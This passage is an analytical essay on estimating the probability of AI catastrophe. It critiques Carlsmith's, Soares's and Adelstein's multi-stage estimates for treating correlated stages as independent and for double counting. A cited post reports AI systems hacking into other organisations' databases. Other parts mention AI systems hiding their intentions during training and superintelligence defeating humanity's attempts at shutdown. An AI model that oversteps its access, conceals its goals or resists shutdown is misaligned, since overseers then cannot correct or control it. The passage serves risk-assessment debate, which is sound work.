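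Adelstein also suggested that someone who was 99% sure of doom, and who found his philosophical views plausible, should drop to about 50%. That is reasonable advice only if the person had not already considered the objection when they arrived at 99%.

### Does adding stages lower the answer?

Another common mistake is to multiply stages as if they were independent. Soares (2021) argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith's method tends to produce answers that are much too low, because people who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each step something like 50%. Whatever the argument is about, six such steps give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them.

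The same effect appears, to a smaller degree, in Soares's own estimates. He gave the claims in a three-step version of the argument probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick guesses for the six-step version multiplied to 69%. He suspects that he too failed to raise the later probabilities enough after assuming the earlier claims were true.

Assuming that alignment is hard should raise the estimated chance of a takeover, as a simple example shows. Suppose AI goals are equally likely to be strongly constrained or barely constrained. If they are strongly constrained, there is a 10% chance that alignment is hard and an independent 10% chance that misaligned systems take over. If they are barely constrained, both chances are 90%, and still independent. Each claim then has a 50% chance overall, so multiplying them as if they were independent overall gives a 25% chance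 that both are true. The correct figure is 41%, the average of 1% and 81%. If we assume that alignment is hard, the chance of a takeover rises from 50% to 82%, because goals are then probably barely constrained.

Because the constraint in this example affects both stages, learning that it holds lowers the estimated risk from 41% to 1%, a larger drop than if it affected only one. Correlated stages therefore raise the total risk and make evidence about their common cause more valuable.

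Carlsmith accepted that a good argument has to capture such correlations, and said he was thinking about revising his fifth factor for this reason. But he replied that some arguments do require many unlikely things to happen. For example, the chance that someone wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark eats them is tiny. He also saw no obvious connection between how hard alignment is and how soon powerful AI arrives.

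Soares also suggests breaking survival into steps. For example, survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these steps would give only a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares offers these figures only to illustrate the method. Carlsmith objects that people might survive without all three, since a less competent research community could still solve an easy problem.

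Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, similarly worries that Carlsmith's factors describe avoiding a catastrophe, when the aim is to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The difference could be large, since ten generations of AI that each carried an independent 5% risk would carry a total risk of about 40%. A constraint that halved the risk from every generation would lower the total to about 22%, but only if it kept working as the systems became more capable.

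A group of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events, later gave probabilities for Carlsmith's six claims. Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) that they gave a 58% chance that alignment is difficult, higher than his 40%, but only a 5% chance that high-impact failures would lead to human disempowerment. Their median estimates for the six claims multiply to about 0.2%, but their median estimate for all six being true was 1%. Part of this gap could arise because the product of medians generally doesn't equal the median of the products. The gap is still a good reason to ask people for the overall probability as well as the factors.

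### The dispute over 2.6%

Adelstein's more recent estimate concerns misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone. It multiplies the chances that each of five safeguards fails:

| What could prevent disaster | Chance that it does, if the earlier ones fail |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training produces good enough goals | 70% |
| Better alignment methods solve the problem | 70% |
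| AI does something alarming and people shut it down in time | 60% |
| Superintelligence is unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

This gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. He was still defending that figure in February 2026 in Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026). He separately estimates a risk of about 8% that people will use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. His 8% figure from 2023 was a different estimate, for AI ending humanity.

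The orthogonality thesis has no separate line in the table. Adelstein's views about AI goals mostly support the 70% in the second line. He thinks training makes an AI want roughly what its developers reward, rather than a random goal, and that catastrophe would probably require a goal of maximising something without limit. Someone who agrees with him would count the limits on AI goals twice by multiplying 2.6% by a further discount for them, because the 70% already includes one.

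Harms, who works at MIRI, replied in early 2026 that the calculation commits the multiple-stage fallacy. He points out that some of the reasons for optimism in the third line, such as directing an AI's drives through reinforcement learning and training it in many environments, also support the second. But the third line is supposed to assume that ordinary training has failed. If that failure makes us give the better methods only a 30% chance of success, the total rises from 2.6% to 6.0%.

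Harms read the second line as referring specifically to reinforcement learning from human feedback. A commenter under *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the LessWrong version of Harms's reply, objected that Adelstein was using the term loosely for current alignment methods in general. Harms accepted that, if so, much of his criticism of the second line might fail. But the broader reading makes the double counting worse, since Adelstein then has to assume in the third line that even more methods have failed.

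Harms also thinks 60% is far too high for the fourth line. The AI would have to be frightening, and people would have to notice, work together against it, win, and then keep the technology banned more or less permanently. Harms says that five steps with an 80% chance each have only about a one-in-three chance of all happening, using one of Adelstein's own remarks against him. Using that figure with the 30% would raise the total risk to about 10%.

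This last argument has the same weakness as the estimate Harms is criticizing, because the five steps aren't independent. A government frightened enough to shut down a superintelligence is also more likely to ban the next one. Harms is more convincing about the overlap between the second and third lines, where Adelstein used some of the same evidence twice.

Harms recommends using only two stages, whether we build superintelligence and, if we do, whether it turns out fine. All the reasons for expecting acceptable goals then belong in the second stage, where it is harder to count any of them twice. But a single number for that stage doesn't show whether someone is optimistic about the AI's goals or about people's ability to contain it.

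### Size of goal space or evidence about training?

The same constraint can halve one person's estimate and barely change another's. Halving Carlsmith's third factor changes the odds that alignment is hard from 2:3 to 1:4, which multiplies them by 0.375. By the odds rule, the same evidence should multiply everyone's odds by 0.375. The table shows the result for three starting points, with Carlsmith's other five factors unchanged.

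| Chance that alignment is hard, before | After | Total risk before | Total risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (Carlsmith's figure) | 20% | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| 90% (Soares's figure) | 77% | 11.6% | 9.9% |
| 99.9999% | 99.9997% | 12.8% | 12.8% |

Someone might reach the last row by reasoning from the size of goal space. Harms describes alignment as trying to find "a small region in a near-infinite-dimensional space". If the region's relative size alone determined the probability, failure would look almost certain.

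Carlsmith bases his 40% estimate on training and incentives. He considers whether selecting for good behaviour works, whether a system could hide its intentions, and whether competition would push companies to deploy it anyway. A constraint that dealt with one of these problems could lower that estimate a lot.

*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026) is an estimate of this second kind that explicitly includes AI goals. It lists ways humanity could avoid doom, one of which is that intelligence leads to moral goodness. The post lowers the probability of this partly because AI systems have become more intelligent but have still done things they admit are wrong, such as hacking into other organisations' databases. It calls this evidence fairly weak, which seems right, since misbehaviour by some systems doesn't show that goodness and intelligence are unrelated.

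The post's eleven claims imply a 42% risk. The post then averages this with superforecasters' estimate of 0.88%, giving theirs 60% of the weight, for an overall figure of about 17%. If a new constraint halved the 42%, the overall figure would fall to about 9%. But some superforecasters may have given low numbers because they already expected AI goals to be limited in this way. If so, the 17% already includes part of the constraint's effect, and the fall should be smaller.

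Estimates based on training are also more likely to account for a constraint already. If someone arrived at 40% by watching how language models behave, learning that AI goals use human concepts might justify much less than a halving. Someone who reasoned only from the size of goal space should apply the full reduction, but a factor of two or three would not be nearly enough to change their mind.
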